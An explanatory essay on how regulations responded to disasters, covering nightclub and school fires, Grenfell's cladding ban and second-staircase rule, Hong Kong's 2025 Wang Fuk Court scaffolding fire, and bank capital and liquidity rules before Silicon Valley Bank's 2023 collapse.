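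According to F.E. Moran, a fire-protection company, Boston had also not adopted NFPA's 1942 code, which accepted revolving doors as required exits only if they could collapse. The company's account of the dates is inconsistent, but if it is right, the rule existed before the fire.

The best-known result of the Cocoanut Grove fire is the rule requiring hinged doors beside revolving doors. The rule is very specific, but it costs little and helps people leave in almost any emergency. Boston's fire commissioner also recommended sprinklers in every room used as a restaurant, nightclub or place of entertainment. A rule like that, if applied to existing buildings, would have covered the Station nightclub, which burned sixty years later.

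### Old schools and old nightclubs

A fire on 1 December 1958 at Our Lady of the Angels, a Catholic school in Chicago, killed 92 pupils and three nuns. It started at the bottom of a stairwell. No doors closed off the upper corridor from the stairs, so smoke and heat filled the corridor and trapped many children in their classrooms.

NFPA's 1922 code called for enclosed stairs with smoke-resistant doors, and its only concession to existing schools was to allow a lighter kind of enclosure. So the danger was well known, but Chicago had exempted older schools from its newer building rules. After the 1958 fire at Our Lady of the Angels School in Chicago, many American cities required old schools to make these changes.

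Exemptions for existing buildings are understandable, because owners built lawfully under earlier rules and adding sprinklers or stairs to a finished building is expensive. When NFPA's committee considered requiring sprinklers in existing office buildings of 12 storeys or more, it called the idea radical because it would affect hundreds of buildings. But exempting existing buildings, like exempting existing ferries in 1990, leaves the oldest and often the most dangerous ones unprotected.

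The Station nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, occupied a building from 1946. Sprinkler rules for new buildings did not apply to many clubs that old. According to PHCPPros, a plumbing trade publication, at least four construction codes may have applied to the Station, and nobody knows whether the original building or its later alterations met them.

On 20 February 2003, a band's fireworks lit foam beside the stage at a Rhode Island nightclub. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *NIST Offers Guidelines after R.I. Nightclub Fire*, investigators from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rebuilt the stage area and found that this kind of foam caught fire within 10 seconds. According to PHCPPros, the smoke, heat and crush killed 100 people within 90 seconds.

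An exit rule designed for a slower fire offers little protection when fire spreads that fast. At the rate in the 1922 code, 67 people could pass through each 22 inches of doorway in 90 seconds, half as many as in three minutes. Exits have to be combined with sprinklers and limits on what covers the walls. NIST recommended that nightclub rules ban this kind of foam by name.

In a March 2005 draft, NIST called for sprinklers in every nightclub. Its final report three months later exempted existing clubs with a capacity of 100 or less, according to Insurance Journal (2005). Rhode Island law had already exempted smaller clubs. NIST also urged governments to adopt the model codes and enforce them aggressively, because it thought strict adherence to the existing codes would do much to prevent another such fire. Flammable decoration and a jammed entrance had already killed people at the Cocoanut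 Grove, so these hazards were known, and the main failures at the Station were exemption and weak enforcement.

### Crans-Montana

A fire much like the Station's broke out early on 1 January 2026 at Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. It killed 41 people, most of them teenagers, and injured 115. Sparkler candles set fire to soundproofing foam on the basement ceiling, and some exits were allegedly locked, according to Boursorama's *Incendie de Crans-Montana* (2026).

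Local officials have admitted that nobody inspected the Swiss bar Le Constellation for fire safety after 2019, although the rules required an inspection every year. CNN Portugal's *Suíça. Bar Le Constellation estava sem inspeção há cinco anos* (2026) reported that inspectors in 2015 had looked only at a new terrace and not at changes inside.

It is less clear whether the foam broke any rule. Infostart's *Legalább hat éve nem végeztek tűzvédelmi ellenőrzést a svájci szilveszteri tragédia bárjában* (2026) reports that the mayor, Nicolas Féraud, said the foam was an accepted material when the owners fitted it. He also said that the law did not require inspectors to examine soundproofing on ceilings. If he is right, the yearly inspections might have missed the foam even if they had taken place. But Féraud is under criminal investigation, along with 14 other current or former officials and municipal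 employees and the couple who ran the bar.

Messages from 2019 suggest that the couple knew sparklers could set the bar alight, according to Le News' *Crans-Montana fire* (2026). Il Giornale's *Crans-Montana, Jacques Moretti* (2026) reports that Moretti, one of the couple, told prosecutors on 2 November 2026 that the messages did not refer to the foam and that he had trusted the seller's advice. The official expert report on the cause of the fire, which will also assess the foam, was due in August. The canton's chief prosecutor now expects it no earlier than the end of January 2027, according to La Télé's *Report de la restitution du rapport d’expertise sur Crans-Montana* (2026).

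A known mechanism recurred, and missed inspections probably contributed. Within a week of the fire, the town banned sparklers in nightlife venues, which removes one way to light the foam but leaves the foam on other ceilings. The town also ordered an audit of all its venues and more frequent inspections, which could deal with the wider danger if inspectors check ceiling materials.

### Barricades in classrooms

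After school shootings, some American schools bought bars, wedges and floor bolts that hold a classroom door shut from the inside. Fire codes generally require that people inside be able to open the door in one simple motion, without a key or tool. In 2015 Ohio's legislature ordered the state's building board to write rules allowing such devices. iDigHardware (2019), a blog about door hardware, warned in a post about the Triangle fire that schools that put security ahead of fire safety might be moving backwards.

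A classroom barricade may stop an attacker in the corridor, but it can also trap children who cannot remove it in smoke. An attacker already in the room could use it to keep the police out, as the Germanwings co-pilot used the cockpit door to keep the captain out. At Virginia Tech in 2007, a gunman chained a building's main doors shut from the inside before shooting in its classrooms.

Schools can avoid much of this conflict with an ordinary classroom lock. A teacher can lock the outside handle from inside the room, the inside handle still opens the door, and the police can enter with a key.

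## Cladding and staircase rules after Grenfell, and the Hong Kong fire of 2025

### Fire on the outside of a building

The American exit codes mostly dealt with fires that spread indoors. At Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, most of the fuel was on the outside. A refurbishment finished in 2016 had added plastic foam insulation to the concrete tower and covered the insulation with aluminium composite panels. Each panel had two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns fiercely.

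Shortly before 1 a.m. on 14 June 2017, a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor kitchen in Grenfell Tower. Flames escaped around the window into the cladding and reached the top of the tower in about half an hour. They then spread sideways around the building and entered other flats through the windows, while dripping, burning plastic lit panels lower down. The fire killed 72 people.

Designers of British blocks of flats expect the walls and floors to hold a fire inside the flat where it starts. Everyone else can stay put, and one staircase is enough for the few who have to leave. This reasoning fails when a fire climbs the outside, because it can enter dozens of flats. The London Fire Brigade still advised Grenfell residents to stay in their flats, and changed that advice only at 2.47 a.m. The public inquiry's first report, in 2019, found that the brigade should have ordered an evacuation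 between 1.30 and 1.50, which would probably have saved lives.

### Three earlier fires

The Grenfell inquiry published its final report in September 2024. It concluded that the fire was "the culmination of decades of failure" by central government and the construction industry, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. According to Inside Housing, a trade magazine, the inquiry's account of the government's failure begins in 1991.

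| Fire | What burned | What followed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowsley Heights, Merseyside, 1991 (no deaths) | Newly fitted plastic cladding with a gap behind it | Guidance on the gap behind cladding | The Class 0 rating for panels |
| Garnock Court, Irvine, 1999 (1 dead) | Plastic cladding around a column of windows | A large-scale fire test as another way to comply | Class 0, still accepted without the large test |
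| Lakanal House, London, 2009 (6 dead) | Panels on the outside of the flats | A coroner's request for clearer guidance | The guidance on external walls |

The cladding at Knowsley Heights had a Class 0 rating, which official guidance accepted for the outer surface of tall buildings. Laboratories gave this rating after small-scale tests of how quickly flames spread over a material's surface and how much heat the material gave off. An aluminium composite panel could pass because its metal face shielded the plastic core during the test, but in a large fire the aluminium melts or comes away and the core burns.

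After the Garnock Court fire, a committee of MPs recommended that cladding should either be non-combustible or pass a fire test on a full-size wall. The government accepted the test but did not make it compulsory. It also commissioned its own tests, and in one of them, in 2001, a wall with polyethylene-cored aluminium panels burned violently. The inquiry found that the government kept the results confidential and did not tighten its guidance.

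The Lakanal House coroner asked for clearer guidance in 2013, when ministers were trying to cut regulation. Nearly Legal (2024), a housing-law website, quotes the Grenfell inquiry's finding that the Secretary of State and some junior ministers had enthusiastically supported this policy. Inside Housing adds that the building regulations team was short of staff and more demoralised than senior officials realised.

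Manufacturers also misled their customers. Building's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* lists their dishonesty as one of the causes the inquiry identified. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed test results showing how badly they burned when folded into the shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test wall without disclosing them.

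The law was broad enough. It required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the inquiry's first report found that Grenfell's walls did not. But builders relied on official guidance and product certificates to show they had met this performance-based rule. The guidance was fitted too closely to a laboratory test, rather than to a past accident. After each fire, officials changed something else and left the test in place. England did not begin removing Class 0 and related ratings from its guidance until March 2025.

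### The ban on combustible walls

After Grenfell, ministers chose a prescriptive rule, banning combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings at least 18 metres high from 21 December 2018. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2018), the ban covers flats, hospitals, care homes, student accommodation and boarding-school dormitories. It also applies when an owner converts a building to one of these uses or makes material alterations to it, but does not require owners to replace existing walls.

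The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Final Impact Assessment* (2018) sets the limit at European class A2-s1, d0. Materials in this class barely burn, give off little smoke and shed no burning droplets. With some exemptions, the limit applies to every material in the wall and to balconies. The ban therefore covers more than was involved in the Grenfell fire, and it would have excluded both the tower's insulation and its panels.

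Two fires in 2019 showed the limits of the ban. In June, fire climbed the timber balconies of Samuel Garside House, a six-storey block in Barking, east London, and destroyed 20 flats. In November, fire spread up The Cube, a student block in Bolton clad in high-pressure laminate, which is made of layers of paper or wood fibre bonded with resin. Nobody died in either fire. Both buildings were older than the ban, so it could not have prevented these fires. Even in 2019, it would not have stopped a developer from putting up the same two buildings, because both were below 18 metres, The Cube only just.

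The programme to repair existing towers was narrower than the ban. In 2017 the government concentrated its testing on aluminium composite panels, and its first repair funds, in 2018 and 2019, paid only to replace panels of that kind. Owners of tall blocks with laminate cladding had no comparable fund until 2020. It made sense to start with the panels that had burned at Grenfell, but other claddings could also spread fire, and for almost three years after the fire the government limited its repair funds to the type used there.

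The Building Safety Act of 2022 uses the same 18-metre line to define higher-risk buildings. In its final report, the inquiry called a definition based only on height "essentially arbitrary" and considered a building's use, and the presence of vulnerable people, more relevant. A fire does not behave differently just below 18 metres than just above it, and a low care home whose residents cannot walk may be harder to evacuate than a taller student block.

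A simple height threshold still has advantages. An inspector can check it on a drawing, and a developer knows whether the rule applies before ordering materials. Height also affects danger, because people higher up have further to walk down, and ladders and hoses used from the street reach only so far. A rule that weighed height, use, residents' mobility and materials together would be more accurate, but it would give consultants more to argue about. Manufacturers and builders had exploited that kind of flexibility before Grenfell.

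In 2022 the government kept the 18-metre threshold but tightened the rules above and below it. According to the UK government's *Review of the ban on combustible materials*, it extended the ban to hotels, hostels and boarding houses and issued guidance for residential buildings between 11 and 18 metres. It also banned metal composite panels with an unmodified polyethylene core from buildings of any height or use, but still allowed structural timber in the walls of homes below 18 metres, as Gowling WLG, another law firm, explains. The government estimated that the revised ban would directly cost businesses £33.8 million a year.

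The ban on polyethylene cores is the measure most specific to the Grenfell fire, but it is hard to object to because manufacturers already sold panels with less combustible cores.

### The second-staircase rule

Grenfell had one staircase. Requiring a second was an obvious remedy, but neither of the inquiry's reports recommended it, and ministers announced the rule more than a year before the final report came out.

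In December 2022 the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities proposed requiring two staircases in new residential buildings above 30 metres. Fire chiefs, architects and surveyors pressed for a lower threshold, according to Montagu Evans, a property consultancy, and in July 2023 the government agreed to 18 metres. Edwin Coe's *Second Staircases* explains that the guidance of March 2024 calls for more than one common staircase in blocks of flats whose top storey is 18 metres or higher. The guidance applies from 30 September 2026. Projects approved before then can keep a single staircase if construction is properly under way by 30 March 2028, according to RICS, the surveyors' professional body.

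The RIBA Journal, an architects' magazine, argues that a second staircase gives residents another route out. Firefighters can also climb one staircase while residents come down the other. A second staircase might have helped at Grenfell if the brigade had ordered an early evacuation. But it would have done little for residents who followed the advice to stay in their flats, and walls that did not burn would have dealt with the danger earlier.

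The main drawback of a second staircase is the floor space it takes up. If the staircase and its lobby occupy 20 square metres on every floor, they use 3.3% of a 600-square-metre floor but 6.7% of a 300-square-metre one, so buildings on small city plots lose the largest share of their space. Foot Anstey's *Looking ahead to the new second staircase guidance* predicts that developers will build either below 18 metres or well above it, leaving fewer blocks of between seven and about ten storeys, and that some schemes will lose affordable homes.

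These are a law firm's predictions. Pinsent Masons' *‘Second staircases’ to be mandatory for new buildings above 18m in England* reports that uncertainty about the rule had already put some developments on hold, a result of the long delay as much as of the staircase requirement. In its *Annex C Impact Assessment*, the UK government promises to review the policy. The guidance has been in force only since September 2026, so it's too early to measure its effect on housing supply.

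The best-known evidence against requiring a second staircase is a 2025 study by the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research organisation. It reported that modern single-stair blocks of four to six storeys in New York had about the same rate of fire deaths as other housing in the city. Most American codes require a second staircase above three storeys, and Pew argued for relaxing them. The study is good evidence against a three-storey threshold, although fire deaths in the blocks it studied are so few that a modest difference could go unnoticed. It has little bearing on the English rule, which starts at about seven storeys.

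### Two staircases full of smoke

Each tower at Wang Fuk Court, an estate in Hong Kong's Tai Po district, had two staircases. When fire climbed the first tower on 26 November 2025, smoke filled both staircases almost at once, according to *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026).

The estate's eight towers were more than 30 storeys high. A contractor renovating the outside had wrapped all eight in bamboo scaffolding and netting at the same time. The fire spread to seven of the towers and killed 168 people. A judge-led committee published its findings on 29 October 2026. It thought a cigarette had most likely started the fire, according to The Straits Times' *Who is to blame for Hong Kong's deadly 2025 fire?* (2026). It blamed the contractor, the consultant supervising the work and four government departments.

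The fire began among rubbish on a low roof and stayed small for at least 15 minutes. At about 2.58 p.m. it lit the netting in a recessed corner of the building, and flames reached the top in less than a minute. Apps puts their top speed at 10 metres a second, 75 times the 8 metres a minute at Grenfell.

On every fifth floor, workers had replaced fire-resistant windows with movable boards to make openings from the scaffold, and smoke got into the staircases through them. The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong’s Tai Po fire tragedy* reports that a Labour Department officer told the inquiry the openings resulted from laws against workers climbing on scaffolding. If the officer was right, a rule meant to stop workers from falling created a new risk for residents.

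However, that law did not require anyone to make holes in an escape staircase. According to The Standard's *Independent inquiry condemns contractor and consultant over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire*, the committee found that the openings were unauthorised and that the consultant had approved them immediately. Tests for the inquiry showed that fire-rated glass would have stayed intact and kept the stairwell at 30 to 40°C.

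A second staircase improves safety most when whatever blocks the first is unlikely to block the second. At Wang Fuk Court, residents reached both staircases through the same corner of the building.

### Bamboo, netting and foam

Soon after the fire, the government said it would phase out bamboo scaffolding in favour of metal. The Standard's *Government eyes metal scaffolds but expert points to flammable netting* reported that a former head of the city's observatory questioned whether officials were wrong to blame bamboo. The Development Bureau's *SDEV meets with construction industry on special inspections and regulatory review* reported that the minister responsible for construction also said she suspected rule-breaking rather than the use of bamboo.

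| Item | Role in the fire | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Netting | Carried flames up the towers | Untreated nets broke the rules |
| Foam boards over windows | Dripped burning plastic, helped break windows and hid the fire from residents | Poorly regulated as a "temporary" material |
| Bamboo | Fed the fire, then fell and blocked exits | Lawful |
| Alarms | Gave no automatic warning because someone had switched them off | A failure to keep a required system working |

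Richard Yuen, a fire engineer appointed by the government, tested samples of the netting and burned a three-storey model of one of the recessed corners. According to Sing Tao Headline's *宏福苑听证会 ‧ 持续更新｜宏昌阁起火位置直通两条楼梯 居民逃生无门被迫退回单位* (2026), he told the inquiry that bamboo was the most important of the stored fuels that made the fire so large. But he also thought there would essentially have been no fire with compliant netting. These views are compatible because the netting spread the flames quickly and the bamboo added fuel.

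In July 2026 the committee's lawyers recommended exploring a move away from both bamboo and combustible plastic wraps. *Tai Po fire inquiry panel calls for bamboo scaffolding to be phased* (Ma, 2026) notes that this went against earlier testimony from fire experts and firefighters, who had warned that metal scaffolding could deform in intense heat. The final report made 120 recommendations. A summary in HK01's *宏福苑報告｜提120項改革建議 堵塞監管漏洞 打擊圍標犯罪* lists bans on untreated nets, plastic canvas and foam boards but does not mention bamboo. The Labour Department was still updating its *Code of Practice for Bamboo Scaffolding Safety* (2026) that July.

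The authorities knew about the netting before the disaster. On 18 October 2025, a fire involving bamboo scaffolding injured several people at another building. Three days later, the Buildings Department's circular *Use of Fire Retardant Protective Net/Screen/Tarpaulin/Plastic Sheeting on Facade of Buildings* (2025) called on contractors and building professionals to act. It identified the right hazard 36 days before the Wang Fuk Court fire, but it relied on contractors to comply.

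The committee found that the contractor at Wang Fuk Court had repeatedly submitted suspected forged certificates for its nets. Inspectors announced their visits in advance, which gave the contractor time to replace bad nets, according to Lai in *Wang Fuk Court fire report uncovers six major deficiencies in departments*. The inspectors also accepted certificates sent through a messaging app without having the nets tested. Officials mishandled 46 complaints from residents about safety hazards. The Standard's *Wang Fuk Court hearing completed* reports that another company found the alarm's main switch off a week before the fire and left it off. Prosecutors have charged seven people and two companies with offences including manslaughter.

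Most of the immediate causes involved breaking existing rules, but the rules also had gaps. The authorities treated a contract worth more than HK$330 million, on eight occupied towers, as minor works that did not need their approval. Two professors told the inquiry that Hong Kong's building regulations focused largely on indoor fires (Wong, 2026, *Wang Fuk Court fire result of 'systemic failure' in policy*). England's ban would not have filled this gap, because it covers materials that become part of a wall or balcony, not temporary netting.

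### What Hong Kong changed

The government first ordered the removal of scaffolding nets from all buildings under maintenance, according to China Daily. By 23 November 2026 it had carried out 29 of the committee's recommendations and was preparing changes to six laws, according to *Tai Po fire reform progress reviewed* (2026). The completed measures include fire-retardant netting, a ban on openings in escape routes and a requirement to renovate estates one block at a time, according to The Standard's *Eric Chan says 29 fire safety reforms completed, rest expected next year*.

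Working on one block at a time is the broadest of these measures, because it limits how far a fire can spread regardless of what starts it or which material burns. It also leaves residents with unwrapped towers nearby. Contractors will dislike it because they save money by doing all the blocks together.

The new net standard that Hong Kong adopted in September 2026 is much narrower. The Standard's *New scaffold net standard tightens fire-resistance rules in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that one type of net may now burn for only two seconds after the flame is removed, instead of four. The limit comes from a mainland Chinese standard that took effect on the same day, so the Tai Po fire may not have shaped it. The stricter limit would have made no difference to the cheap nets at Wang Fuk Court, which had no fire retardant.

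The committee's proposals on enforcement address that problem more directly. The committee wants accredited laboratories to test each batch of netting, canvas and other temporary covering, and contractors to get permission before they switch off a fire system. Batch testing would make a forged certificate less useful, but someone would still have to check that the nets on the scaffold came from the batch that passed.

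Singapore also made a rule in response to the fire. From January 2027, builders there must take down timber scaffolds within three months, according to *Singapore tightens scaffold rules to reduce fire risk* (Liew, 2026). This limits the time in which the timber could catch fire. At Wang Fuk Court, the foam boards had covered residents' windows for about 15 months.

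## Bank rules after 2008 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

### How banks failed in 2008

Banks rely on official ratings, as builders in England relied on a fire rating that dangerous panels could earn. Regulators have long rated bonds backed by the American government as almost free of risk, but in March 2023 losses on such bonds led to a run that closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, within two days.

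A bank owes its depositors money that they can withdraw at any time, and it lends much of that money out for years. Its equity is what it owns minus what it owes. This belongs to the shareholders, and regulators count most of it as capital. A bank with $100 of assets and $6 of capital can lose up to $6 and still have enough to repay everyone it owes.

In 2008 banks lost money on mortgages, and on securities built from them, because American house prices had fallen and homeowners were defaulting. Many banks had too little capital. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse that September deepened the panic, had recently reported about $30 of assets for each dollar of equity. A fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets would have wiped out its shareholders. Lehman and others also depended on wholesale funding, which is large loans from other financial firms, often overnight.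 When those lenders began to doubt the banks, they stopped renewing the loans, and the banks had to sell assets into falling markets.

### What regulators required afterwards

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. Much of the detail came from Basel III, an international agreement among bank regulators.

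Banks had to hold more capital, which regulators compare with risk-weighted assets:

capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

The weight is 100% for an ordinary business loan, 20% for a mortgage bond guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, and zero for a US Treasury bond. The minimum ratio for the best kind of capital is 4.5%, and a bank needs another 2.5% to pay dividends and bonuses freely. At the combined 7%, a bank needs $7 of capital for $100 of business loans, $1.40 for $100 of the mortgage bonds and nothing for $100 of Treasuries.

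The liquidity coverage ratio deals with sudden withdrawals:

liquidity coverage ratio = assets that the bank can quickly turn into cash ÷ net cash expected to leave in 30 days of stress

The result must be at least 100%. Regulators set the share of each kind of funding that is assumed to leave. They assume that most short-term money from financial firms would go, as it did in 2008, but only a little of the money in insured household accounts.

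A stress test is a regulator's estimate of a bank's losses in a hypothetical bad economy. The Federal Reserve publishes a scenario covering factors such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, then estimates how much capital each large bank would have left. Banks with larger estimated losses must hold more capital.

### How Silicon Valley Bank grew

SVB served technology and life-science companies, most of them backed by venture capital funds. In 2021 these companies raised unusually large sums from investors and deposited much of the money at SVB. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the review it published in April 2023, the bank's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, while the banking industry's grew by 29%.

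SVB lent out relatively little of this money. Loans made up 35% of its assets, compared with 58% at other large banks, and securities made up 55%, compared with 25%. Most of the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were government-backed mortgage bonds with at least ten years left. These paid a little more than short-term bonds when interest rates were near zero.

Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 for each depositor at a bank, but a start-up may keep several million dollars in one account to pay its staff. About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insured limit, compared with 41% at other large banks.

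Starting in March 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to more than 4.5% within a year to bring down inflation. SVB had contracts that would have protected it against rising rates, but its managers gave them up to maintain short-term profits. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* adds that SVB had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the managers dealt with one breach by changing the assumption in the bank's model about how long customers would keep their deposits there.

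### What a rise in interest rates does to a bond

Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year government bond that pays $1.50 a year. Interest rates then rise by three percentage points, so that a new bond pays $4.50. Anyone who buys the old bond gives up $3 a year for ten years, and will want a discount equal to the present value of those missing payments:

discount = $3 × (1 − 1.045⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.045 = $23.74

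The bond is now worth $76.26, although nobody doubts that the government will repay the full $100. The same rise in interest rates lowers the value of a one-year bond by $2.87 and a thirty-year bond by $48.87.

Bankers use a shortcut based on duration, which is roughly the average number of years until a bond's payments arrive, weighted by their value:

percentage fall in price ≈ duration × rise in interest rates

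At the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity had cost $91.3 billion and had a duration of 6.2 years. A rise of three percentage points in interest rates implies a fall of 18.6% in the bonds' value, or about $17 billion. The actual loss was close to this, at $15.1 billion, based on the market value of $76.2 billion given in *An Interaction-Aware Decision Framework for FDIC-Assisted Distressed Bank Acquisitions* (2026).

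The unrealised loss on these bonds alone was almost as large as SVB's entire equity, which was about $16 billion according to a University of Pennsylvania case study (2024). In a rougher calculation for the whole bank, including its loans, the economist Amit Seru estimated a net loss of $21 billion against $15 billion of equity.

A bank can survive such a loss if its depositors stay. It will eventually get its $100 back, and in the meantime it usually pays depositors less than the market rate, an advantage that can grow as rates rise. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) explains how a run destroys this advantage.

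In their example, a bank has $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in government bonds that pay 3% forever. It owes $90 billion to depositors, who also get 3%. When market rates rise to 4%, the bonds fall in value to $67.5 billion. But if the depositors keep accepting 3%, the present value of what the bank owes them falls by the same amount, and the shareholders' stake is still worth $10 billion.

A depositor who leaves, however, takes out the full sum. Each dollar withdrawn costs the shareholders 25 cents, so their $10 billion is gone once depositors withdraw $40 billion. If $80 billion of the deposits are uninsured, the bank is safe as long as those depositors expect no more than half of them to leave. If they expect more to leave, each has good reason to withdraw first.

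### The run of March 2023

In the second half of 2022 investors put much less money into start-ups, which began to spend their bank deposits. SVB could not easily sell the bonds it had promised to hold. Accounting rules let a bank value such bonds at cost only if it keeps them, so selling some would generally have forced SVB to show the loss on all of them. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds, at a loss of $1.8 billion after tax, and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors.

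Many of SVB's customers shared the same investors and followed one another on social media. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, according to American Action Forum's *The Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). SVB told its supervisors that it expected more than $100 billion of further withdrawals the next day. Together, the two sums were about 85% of its deposits. California's bank regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

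The deposit runs of 2008 were far slower than the run on Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve, Wachovia lost about $10 billion over eight days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over sixteen.

SVB did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it lacked the arrangements to borrow quickly. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would have made the failure more orderly but probably would not have prevented it.

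Signature Bank and First Republic Bank also failed that spring. Metrick notes in *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023* that three of the four largest bank failures in American history took place within two months. The government guaranteed the uninsured deposits at SVB and offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value. Seru thinks these measures reduced the danger of further runs in the short term, but left the losses in place and gave banks less reason to be careful in future.

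### Dangers the rules left out

Risk weights reflect how likely a borrower is to default, so they hardly distinguish a government bond that matures next month from one that matures in thirty years. With a 20% risk weight and a 7% capital requirement, SVB needed only about $1.3 billion of capital for its held-to-maturity bonds, less than a tenth of the value those bonds lost. The bank's capital of $13.7 billion was 12.1% of its risk-weighted assets, which was better than average for a large bank, but only 6.5% of its total assets.

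The risk weights for government-backed bonds date from 1988, so they can't have been a response to the 2008 crisis. Regulators kept them when they raised capital requirements after the crisis, even though they knew the danger of rising interest rates. Jiang and colleagues point out that nearly a third of American savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s and 1990s because rates surged and their long-term mortgages lost value. As with the loss of the *Princess Victoria*, later rules neglected the mechanism behind an earlier disaster.

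SVB's capital ratio also left out its unrealised losses. Banks report bonds they may sell before maturity, called available-for-sale bonds, at market value, but banks of SVB's class could choose to ignore losses on these bonds when calculating capital. The Federal Reserve estimated that including these losses would have cut SVB's ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. Including the losses on its held-to-maturity bonds as well, with the same allowance for tax, lowers the ratio to about 0.5%.

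There is a reasonable case for leaving such losses out, but it assumes that depositors will stay, and SVB's were unusually likely to leave. If depositors do stay, the bank can keep its bonds, and their current price has no effect on what it finally receives. Counting the loss on bonds without the gain from cheap deposits would then make the bank look weaker than it is.

The assumed withdrawals were also too small. The Federal Reserve calculated that in February 2023 SVB would have had 82.6% of the liquid assets that the full liquidity rule required, a shortfall of about $14 billion. Those figures imply an assumed net outflow of about $80 billion over 30 days. SVB's customers withdrew or were about to withdraw about $142 billion in two days.

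The main scenarios in the stress tests resembled 2008, with a deep recession in which house prices and shares collapsed and interest rates fell or stayed close to zero. Falling rates raise the value of long bonds, so these scenarios could not have revealed SVB's main weakness. The Federal Reserve had included higher inflation and quickly rising rates in a milder scenario for 2015. Congress reduced the number of required scenarios from three to two in 2018, and the Federal Reserve dropped the milder one.

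### Losses at other banks

Jiang and colleagues estimated how much value every American bank's assets had lost because of the rise in interest rates. They grouped each bank's loans and securities by time left to maturity, then applied the fall in market prices for bonds of similar maturity between early 2022 and early 2023. On average, banks' assets had lost 10% of their value. The losses totaled $2.2 trillion, almost as much as all the capital in the banking system before rates rose.

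Other economists have found smaller totals, of $1.75 trillion and $1.1 trillion. Jiang and colleagues' more cautious method, which assumes that many borrowers repay early, gives a loss of more than $1 trillion. They also cite a finding that interest-rate swaps, the contracts banks usually use to protect themselves against rising rates, covered only about 6% of the banking system's assets.

About 500 banks had proportionally larger losses than SVB, and a tenth of banks had less capital. But uninsured deposits funded 78% of SVB's assets, and only 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured funding. If half of the uninsured depositors at every bank had withdrawn their money, 186 banks would have been left with assets worth less than their insured deposits.

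Only a few banks failed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their method identifies banks where a run is possible but does not estimate how likely one is. The government's rescue may also have prevented further runs. The study is therefore better evidence that the rules had missed a large loss across the banking system than that hundreds of banks were about to collapse.

### The exemptions of 2018 and 2019

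Many people blamed SVB's failure on the removal of rules rather than their design. In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold for the stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted a "tailoring rule" that sorted large banks into four categories. SVB entered the fourth, which had the lightest requirements, when its average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021. Long transition periods delayed even those requirements, and SVB's first official stress test was due in 2024.

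The Federal Reserve reconstructed how SVB would have fared under the earlier rules.

| Earlier requirement | SVB's likely result |
|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | Below 100% at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023 |
| Enough stable funding for a year | Met |
| Capital after losses on available-for-sale bonds | 10.4%, still well above 7% |
| Capital of at least 3% of total assets and some other commitments | Met |
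| Yearly official stress test from 2020 | Unknown, but the scenarios did not include rising rates |
| The bank's own stress tests, with scenarios based on its particular risks | Unknown, but they might have revealed the danger |

The liquidity ratio is the best evidence for blaming the exemptions. Under the full rule, SVB would have been short of the required liquid assets by 27% in September 2022, about 9% in December 2022 and about 17% in February 2023. Under the reduced version planned for banks of its class, it would have passed in all three months.

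The February shortfall of $14 billion was a third of what customers withdrew on 9 March, so filling it would not have stopped the run. But the rule could have helped earlier, because a bank that was failing it and had to publish its ratio every quarter would have had to change its business months before its customers panicked. The Federal Reserve notes that SVB might also have limited its size or foreign business to stay outside the stricter rules.

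The other results in the table are evidence against the earlier rules. SVB would have met a requirement for stable funding shortly before depositors tried to withdraw most of its funding in two days.

regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's own conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* rejects the blame placed on the 2018 Act and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises. The rate rises did cause the bond losses, but they hit every bank, and most survived.

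### Problems that supervisors saw

Supervisors had found many of SVB's weaknesses. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors rated its liquidity "strong" in May 2021, and they did not downgrade any of its ratings between 2017 and August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but it failed before they delivered the agreement.

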